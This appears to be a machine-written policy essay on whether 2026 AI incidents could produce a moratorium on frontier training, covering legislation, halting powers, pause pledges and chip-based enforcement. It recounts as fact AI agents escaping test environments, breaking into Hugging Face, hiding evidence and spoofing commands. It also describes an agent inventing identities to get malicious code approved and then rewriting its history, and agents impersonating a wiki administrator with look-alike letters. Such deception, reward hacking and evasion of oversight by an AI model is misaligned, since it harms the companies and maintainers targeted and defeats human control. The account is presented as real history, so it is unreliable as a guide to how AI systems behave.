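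States may move faster than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a group of experts to recommend stronger safety laws within two months and took a first step toward a "kill switch" for rogue models. He also complained of Washington's "abject failure" to oversee AI.

### Australia, Britain and the European Union

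Australia was affected more directly than most countries. On 23 September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a website that reports statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The incident stayed out of public view for three months even though it involved the government's own computers. Australia does not appear to have restricted OpenAI's work afterwards, and it could have done little to stop training in another country.

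Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. During the most intense weeks of the debate, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model. A parliamentary committee recommended establishing the institute in law and passing a dedicated AI law, though its report was about human rights and the committee had probably started work on it before July. King Charles hosted AI executives at a private summit in Scotland, where he urged them to establish controls.

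European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen responded to Amodei's essay rather than to a particular incident. She promised to work with Britain and Canada on testing, and to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could help them "pace the frontier". The Commission also joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory tests.

The three governments had different reasons to act, but none of them tried to stop training. Most frontier developers are American, so foreign governments can more easily threaten to bar a model from their markets than stop a company from building it. Unlike a summit invitation, a market ban could still cost a company enough to change its plans.

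### The argument about China

Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying the United States would "lose our edge to China". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, also oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Under his bill, the new department would work with the State Department to pursue such an agreement, but the American pause would not depend on one.

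Politicians and executives disagree about how far the United States is ahead of China. Trump told the UN that it was ahead "by a lot", while Amodei put the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the lead is nine months and Chinese developers continue at their present speed, a six-month American halt would cut it to three. Waiting for a new department to hire staff and write rules could easily use up the rest. If Trump is right, the United States should be able to halt briefly and stay ahead, but Amodei's estimate gives it more reason to insist that China join.

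The administration's policy on computer chips complicates its argument that a moratorium would put the American lead in AI at too much risk, because selling chips to China could help China catch up. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments.

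Congress may tighten the rules. After a security scandal at Nvidia in November, members of both parties pushed to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and both Johnson and Jeffries supported the idea. This looks like Kingdon's policy window, since several chip bills already existed and the defence bill was a large one they could be attached to. Supporters of an AI moratorium have had plenty of attention since July but nothing as convenient to attach it to. By slowing Chinese developers, chip restrictions might reduce the ground American developers would lose during a pause, but they might also make the Chinese government less willing to agree to one.

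China's public statements have been friendlier than Johnson's argument suggests. American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). None of this commits China to slow down, but Johnson did not cite any Chinese refusal, and the United States does not seem to have proposed a joint halt.

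The dialogue has modest aims. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warning of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

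A warning channel could still help. If an American AI agent attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened. But the channel would not let either country check whether the other is training a new model, and the game theory models suggest that such checks would make a joint halt possible. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections, but the two governments have not announced one.

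### The limits that voters passed

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided on dozens of local measures about data centres and chose restrictions almost every time. The number of measures varies by source and date. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* gives final results for 41. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used a tracker that listed 45, some of them still uncounted the morning after the vote. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* also cites a second tracker, which listed 46. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) and Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) give other figures.

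| Source | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The National Law Review | 41 | Voters favoured limits in 40 |
| The New Republic | 41 | Limits won in at least 33 |
| Engadget | 45 | Limits won in 33 and led in 6; one lost; 5 had no results yet |
| Tom's Hardware, second tracker | 46 | Limits won or led in 44 |
| Mother Jones | Nearly 40 | The industry won one |
| Crowell & Moring | No total | Voters passed "over 40" restrictions |

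Forty out of 41 is the safest figure because it comes from a complete count. The figures probably differ partly because each source included different kinds of measures. The tracker Engadget used, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), counts zoning referendums and advisory questions as well as bans. The second tracker lists 33 measures that would have limited data centres and 13 that would have permitted them, and voters were rejecting 11 of those 13. Those rejections restrict data centres, but they are measures that failed, so "over 40" is probably too high for measures that passed.

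The New Republic's headline also says that ten states "voted to ban" data centres, but the votes were local and no state voted for a ban. At least six were outright bans. Others capped a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or imposed a delay of about 180 days.

Electricity bills came up repeatedly. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, said people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door, according to a Capital B story that Mother Jones republished. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists land use and local control, and Tom's Hardware mentions noise. These concerns match the reasons people gave in the August survey, in which distrust of AI was a minority concern.

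The votes show that people can restrict a rich industry when they care enough. According to the campaign group Data Center Resistance, technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. But the local campaigns had advantages that a campaign against frontier training lacks. Voters could see or hear what they objected to, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so nobody had to persuade a legislature to write them. Trump could not veto the result, and opponents could not plausibly say that a town in Ohio would lose the AI race by refusing one data center.

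Still, local limits have done little so far to slow the industry. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts were due to come online by 2027. The delayed capacity is about 6% of that. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, and some of those would fit under a 25-megawatt cap. Over several years, enough local limits might make computing power scarcer and slow development a little, but they would not test whether any model was safe.

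### Whether the incidents caused these responses

Several of the responses had begun before the public knew about the break-in. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) dates from March, so the idea of a moratorium in response to AI had reached Congress well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An incident can still help an existing proposal, as Kingdon's theory predicts, but the evidence for that would be new support after the incident.

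There is some evidence that the incidents influenced lawmakers. Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills and cited agents that had escaped from controlled environments. The press release for the Sanders-Casar bill, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, first cites models that get around restrictions to hack into computers. It also cites new viruses, automated research and companies that say they want to slow down while racing ahead, so the incidents were one argument among several. Sanders and Casar were also already willing to regulate AI before July. It would be much better evidence if a Republican who had opposed a moratorium now supported one, but none appears to have changed position this way.

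Insiders' warnings make it even harder to isolate the effect of the incidents. Roll Call attributed lawmakers' concern in September to dire warnings from the industry, and The Indian Express mentioned Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that month, saying his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The break-in may have prompted some of those warnings. If so, it influenced Congress partly by frightening the people who build AI, and might have had much less influence if they had called it a glitch.

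The absence of a moratorium by December is weak evidence that incidents cannot produce one, because legislation is slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought the summer's incidents had a 20% chance of eventually leading to a moratorium, and that a moratorium, if it came, had a 10% chance of coming within five months. After five months without one, they should lower their 20% estimate to about 18%.

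In the hopeful case, a national moratorium would arrive roughly between the summers of 2027 and 2028. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so if he keeps refusing and Congress cannot override him, that whole period could pass without a moratorium. Nobody could then tell from this episode alone whether the incidents were too mild or whether they would have led to a moratorium under a different president.

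## Powers and promises to halt AI, and when they were used

Officials can order a developer to stop right after an incident only if they already have the legal power to do so. They have used such powers against self-driving cars, ChatGPT and, in June 2026, two of Anthropic's models. They acted within days or weeks, far faster than a legislature could. In every case they restricted where or to whom a company could offer its system, but the company could keep developing the next one.

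### Two car companies and a chatbot

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators later found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the day after the crash. A week later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had courted the company, told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's tests there. Ducey had allowed the tests by executive order, so he could stop them without asking the legislature. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May and resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December, with Pennsylvania's permission.

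Toyota and Nvidia also suspended their tests on public roads after the crash. The hopeful case predicts such pauses by companies not involved in an incident, although Nvidia had some connection to this one because it supplied Uber with computing hardware. Waymo, Uber's main rival in Arizona, continued testing.

California had a more formal system. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

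According to the DMV, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging and did not give them the full version until 13 October. Cruise disputed this. If the DMV was right, poor disclosure accounts for half of the time the agency took to act. Cruise never regained the permits, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

EU law lets every national data protection authority order a company to stop processing personal data, whether or not the company needs a permit to operate. Italy's authority used this power against OpenAI in 2023. On 20 March, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting the personal data it trained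 on and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users. The authority then published a list of changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making some of them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with guardrails to keep the public from using the model's full hacking abilities. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

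The order followed a warning from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, would not confirm this. He said the decision rested on a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global.

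Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. White House adviser David Sacks claimed that the administration had first asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused.

The government lifted the order on 30 June (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

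The government issued the order because it feared misuse, not in response to a misalignment incident. But the order showed that the United States could take a frontier model off the market within hours, on evidence that the developer disputed. Soon afterwards, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default. It may have agreed more readily because Anthropic had just lost access to its own product.

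The government has not published the legal basis for the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the rules it administers, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department can send these letters about activities it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and it has often used them to restrict sales of chip technology to China.

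It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could perhaps have treated the model's dangerous answers as exports, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the letter targeted the models themselves and identified no controlled outputs. Anthropic complied and the order lasted less than three weeks, so no court seems to have settled the question.

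### What the four cases share

| System | Trigger | Power | Time to action | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test cars | A death | Governor's control over tests on state roads | 8 days | About two months, until Uber left Arizona | Uber closed its operation there |
| Cruise taxis | A serious injury; disputed disclosure | Driverless permits | 22 days | Over 13 months | General Motors stopped funding the taxis |
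| ChatGPT in Italy | A data leak and wider privacy concerns | Data protection law | 10 days | Four weeks | OpenAI made changes |
| Fable 5 | A reported way around its guardrails | Probably export control law | 3 days after release | 18 days | Anthropic made security promises |

In each case an official already controlled something the company needed, such as access to the roads or to Italians' data. The official could therefore skip two of the hardest steps between an incident and a moratorium: showing that the system was misaligned and showing that later ones would be worse. This also means a halt can come from a politician who liked the technology, as Ducey did until the crash.

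The severity of the harm does not explain how fast officials acted. They responded fastest to Fable 5, which had not hurt anyone as far as the public knew, and slowest to Cruise, whose taxi had badly injured someone. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but officials' powers and their willingness to use them seem to matter at least as much as the harm.

None of these halts was a moratorium. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco while Cruise's cars were off the road, and OpenAI could keep training models while Italians could not use ChatGPT. In the United States, a developer does not need a permit to begin a frontier training run, and no standing regulator has the power to suspend one.

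### What the laws allow now

Ten days before the Fable 5 letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

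That clause left intact the powers officials already had under other laws, so Commerce could still restrict Fable 5 soon afterwards. But because of the clause, the order creates no permit that an official could withdraw. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against it.

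The arrangement may have become less voluntary since then. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Fable 5 turned the arrangement into a de facto licensing system that Congress never authorised. The administration finished the details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October it was still unclear which models the system covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Even if the government can now delay a model's release, the developer could still use it internally.

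An essay in War on the Rocks calls for the kind of formal body that the order was written to avoid. It warns that unpredictable halts could push customers towards cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law.

If an official had wanted to stop OpenAI on 21 July 2026, the day after the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, the Commerce Department could have tried another export letter. But many of the affected models' users would have been OpenAI's own staff, and its American employees could have continued training. Executive Order 14409 also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack.

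The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models 12 days later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore threaten sales in Europe, but it would struggle to order an end to a training run in Texas. The Act's incident reporting rules also have a gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Act defines "serious incidents" for AI systems (finished products or set-ups) but does not adapt the definition for the models inside them.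 A voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap by asking developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

American state AI laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An auditor could find that a developer's safeguards do not work, but none of these laws gives the auditor or the state a general power to stop the developer from training.

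Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that written safety plans will constrain a developer that does not want to be constrained. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its actual decisions.

OpenAI has proposed writing the three state laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal would also strengthen the federal centre that evaluates frontier models. That would make the centre more like a standing regulator, but it would still need the authority to act on a bad result.

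Congress could go further and require approval before a company trains or releases a dangerous model. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how opponents might challenge such a law in court, including free speech claims under the First Amendment, claims under the Fourteenth Amendment, and claims that an agency has acted improperly. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if legislators write it carefully. They might not take that care with a bill drafted in the week after a disaster.

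### The promise to pause

Where no law can stop a developer, its own promises matter more. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if their development outpaced its safeguards. Except in extreme emergencies, the promise did not depend on what rivals did.

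The company loosened this promise over time. The October 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without comparable protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In May 2025 the company applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. It had the safeguards ready, so it did not have to pause.

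Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer promised to stop when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, which is essentially the prisoner's dilemma from the game theory models. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

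These are good reasons to want an agreement, but nearly all of them were foreseeable when the company made the promise in 2023. Critics could reasonably conclude that it had kept the promise only while doing so was easy. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, welcomed its emphasis on public risk reports but worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could build up gradually without any single moment causing alarm.

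In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. Scientific American reported that the leading companies would all have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down, because he believed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic's pauses later that summer are some evidence against this view, though they were short.

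In his November essay, Amodei also promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would know. The 2023 policy was better in this respect, because it at least listed safeguards for outsiders to look for.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for a halt to further development if a model reached a "Critical" level of capability before the company had adequate safeguards.

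To explain its August 2026 slowdown, OpenAI cited evidence about Astra that closely matches that framework's description of Critical hacking ability. Having a written threshold may therefore have made a pause more likely, even though OpenAI itself decided when it had met the conditions for restarting.

### A compulsory wait

Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, so that AI systems don't improve themselves faster than people can check the results. Lotz describes such speed limits as one of five principles that Amodei wants in legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and pacing the frontier.

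Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days. Without a wait, it could use each model for research for all 120 days before the next one arrived. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would leave 106 days, a legal wait of 60 days would leave 60, and one of 90 days would leave 30. The developer could still use older models during the wait, so research would slow by less than the share of days lost.

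A wait would also give officials an existing halt to extend, which they lack at present. If evaluators found during the first month that a model was breaking out of its test environment, an agency could extend the halt instead of writing a new emergency order, and the developer would have to show that the model was ready.

For this to work, the law would have to define a new model strictly enough that companies could not pass off a large improvement as an update. Inspectors would need to see how employees and their agents used models inside the company, which is much harder to observe than a public release. The agency would need enough skilled staff to decide before the waiting period ended. Foreign developers could ignore an American law, which is partly why Amodei proposed in September that a deal with China include a speed limit, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an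 AI Deal With China*.

### Limits tied to capability

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stay below common limits until they understood their models better. Such a limit could stop a company before an incident occurred, and it would not require anyone to prove what an agent had been pursuing.

It would need good measurements of both how capable a model is and how well people understand it. David Manheim pointed out that perplexity is a flawed measure of capability. Understanding may be harder to measure, because a developer that found no hidden misbehaviour might have an honest model or a poor method of looking, and would have a commercial reason to believe the model was honest.

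Someone independent would therefore have to decide when the developers had reached the milestone. The developers would also need legal protection to agree on a limit together, and there would have to be penalties for a company that broke it. Without these measures, any company could rewrite the limit when it reached it, which was also the weakness of Anthropic's 2023 promise.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

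A more drastic plan would make training physically difficult. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a pause of about ten years, enforced by chip design. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training and instead make inference-only chips, which can run an existing model efficiently but restrict operations that training requires. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. People could keep using today's AI, so a pause would cost the economy much less than switching AI off.

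Fithian argues that a few governments could control the supply of new chips, because one Dutch company makes all the most advanced machines for printing them and one German company makes the mirrors for those machines. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks export controls need this sort of physical chokepoint, which access to software lacks.

The millions of training chips already in use are a harder problem. Governments would have to find and register nearly all of them, then check that their owners were not training new models. Fithian points out that the chips are expensive and appear in sales contracts and tax returns. Cheating would also require a very large number of chips. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra.

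If training such a model takes 100,000 chips five months, a secret data centre with 5,000 similar chips would need 100 months, or more than eight years, which is most of the pause. But if researchers found a method that needed a tenth of the computing power, the same centre could finish in ten months.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspectors can check only the chips they know about, so they cannot rule out better methods being developed and used in secret data centres. Inspectors could also look for forbidden research by scanning what people ask existing models to do. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so they would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be confident that nobody was using a model for such research.

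The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause as long as each can verify that the other has done so. Holliday thinks the United States could stop alone for a while, which might interest China in joining, but the full ten years would require both countries. Fithian says the verification tools are still in development. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political will, but that policymakers could change their minds quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure.

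Even then, governments could not use the new chips to stop a dangerous training run the next day, because factories would need time to make them. Officials would first have to halt training on existing chips, which would require a law that the United States does not yet have. They would also have to leave some training chips available, under supervision, to repair released models.

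## Which kinds of incident could change policy

A legal power to halt AI has no effect unless an official is willing to use it. Some incidents would give officials a much stronger reason to do so than others, and the amount of harm is only part of the difference. A model that lies in a laboratory test may alarm specialists but not interest the public. A week-long blackout would alarm everyone, but people might never agree that AI caused it.

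The table compares six kinds of incident and gives the step towards a moratorium that seems most likely to fail for each.

| Incident | Step most likely to fail | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour in a laboratory test | People take it to predict worse | Models lied and tried to escape in tests before 2026, and nobody halted development | The artificial set-up makes the behaviour easy to dismiss |
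| Escape from a test that harms a company | Someone with the power to halt acts | After the escapes of 2026, two developers paused some work but no government imposed a halt | Developers will stop for about as long as the repairs take |
| Infrastructure outage | People attribute it to misalignment | In November 2026 many voters suspected a cyberattack, while the organisations affected reported ordinary faults | A real case would look like a bad update at first |
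| Deadly accident | The halt binds rivals | Arizona suspended Uber's tests after a death, and Waymo kept driving | Officials will stop the product that killed someone long before they stop training |
| AI-assisted pandemic | People attribute it to misalignment | People still dispute where COVID came from | The public will blame whoever released the virus, and want AI to help find a vaccine |
| Failed attempt to seize control | It happens while people can still respond | None, since nobody has reported a serious attempt | It would be the most convincing of the six, but the first serious attempt might succeed |

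If someone started a pandemic with AI's help, that would be misuse rather than misalignment, so campaigners would need a different argument for a halt. A deadly accident seems the most likely of the six to bring a quick official order, because officials have already issued one after a single death.

### Whether the agents of 2026 were "going rogue"

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures the real issues. OpenAI's own explanation of the Hugging Face incident was fairly technical. According to War on the Rocks, the company attributed much of the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend, and to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself. On this view, engineers built a leaky test environment and the agents looked for the easiest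 route to a high score.

Others think the agents did what safety researchers had long warned about. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, an opinion piece, argues that the agents crossed a line by organising without permission and hiding evidence. METR and Redwood found "spoofing", where an agent appears to run one command but runs another, in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. AND Magazine acknowledges that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a person.

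In other incidents, agents did try to fool people. Techdirt describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In another incident, OpenAI agents turned an old German-language wiki into a message board. They created an account that seemed to belong to the wiki's administrator by replacing a Latin "e" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter.

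The two views differ less than they seem to, because breaking into a company to raise a test score is a kind of misalignment even though it requires no malice or wish to rebel. The War on the Rocks essay argues that this is more troubling than a story about rebellion, because it means ordinary training can produce deception.

Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face. Some may have lacked the time or the opportunity, but others refused, including one that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Either better containment or refusal by every agent would have stopped the attack.

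The sceptics' stronger argument is that OpenAI had asked the agents in this test to break into software, so it is less surprising that they broke into the wrong software than if they had been doing a company's accounts. This argument does not apply to the agent that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September, because its task was to answer a research question.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how later systems will behave. If agents cheat because tests reward cheating, better tests and scoring might solve the problem. But if capable agents tend to cut corners whenever they have a target, they should also do so in ordinary work, for example by deceiving customers to meet a sales target. The case for a moratorium depends much more on this second forecast. Campaigners would do well to argue for it directly and avoid the word "rogue", which opponents can attack without discussing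 later systems.

Officials can sometimes act without determining what an AI system was pursuing, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. But they do need to know that an AI system was involved, and in November 2026 many people wrongly thought they knew this.

### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November, Microsoft's email and office services failed. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departing flights in the United States for about five hours. Several more failures followed within days, and social media users were quick to blame hackers and rogue AI. The organisations gave these causes:

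| Service | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | A hidden software defect that heavy traffic exposed |
| Air traffic control | 13 November | Incompatible network equipment |
| Chase bank | 16 November | A software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Equipment problems |
| National Security Agency's internal network | 17 November | Routine maintenance |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |

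Microsoft's account is the most detailed. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft had introduced the defect in July without noticing it. In November, a routine transfer of Teams traffic put extra load on the affected servers while about 14% of their capacity was already out of service. As some servers failed, their traffic moved to the others, until more than 80% had stopped responding. In its preliminary report, Microsoft explicitly ruled out AI agents.

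The explanation of the ground stop kept changing. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), technology executive T.J. Marlin listed causes that officials had offered, including a copper wire, a vendor, an overloaded network and a router. Four days after the failure, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the root cause was still unclear. On 30 November the contractor L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris also said a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, says the device worked as the installer had configured it, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

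The companies still disagree about who was at fault, but neither blames AI. Duffy said that the FAA's own AI tool played no part, and the agency's head reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related". These organisations have reasons to protect themselves, but a contractor looking for an excuse might have preferred to blame an AI attack rather than equipment it had just installed.

AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other failures. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies have to repair huge numbers at once, which strains old systems. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier. If, hypothetically, one repair in 10,000 caused a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure in a month would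 rise from under 2% to 13%.

This theory does not fit the two largest outages well. The defect behind Microsoft's outage dated from July and surfaced because of traffic, and the FAA's contractor was replacing old wiring, not repairing a flaw that AI had found. The theory may fit the banks and the National Security Agency better. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes their problems to security repairs, though Chase and the agency described the causes only vaguely.

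Marlin thought so many failures in a week were too improbable to be a coincidence, but that depends on how often such failures normally happen. If independent outages make national news once a week on average, the chance that a given year includes a week with six or more is about 3%. If they average two a week, the chance is about 58%. Reporters also look harder for outages once a few have caused alarm, so a cluster can seem tighter than it is.

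Many voters also doubted that the outages were a coincidence. In a survey of 1,050 likely voters, Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% were unsure. The published result does not include how many blamed AI. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% were worried about major cyberattacks. Most of Costco's expensive generators had sold out online by 15 November, according to The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust*.

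The public can therefore become frightened before anyone knows the cause, and mistaken fear could in principle lead to a moratorium. But after the outage, the main request to Congress was for better air traffic equipment. WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* reports that Duffy nearly doubled his funding request, to $50 billion, and that President Trump thought Congress was now "very receptive". The overhaul had begun the year before, so the outage helped an existing proposal, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts.

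If an AI agent causes a later outage, officials' first statements may sound much like those of November. Engineers would need time to rule out a faulty router or a bad update. People who remembered the earlier false alarm might not believe anyone who blamed AI, even with good evidence.

### Deaths, victims and who built the system

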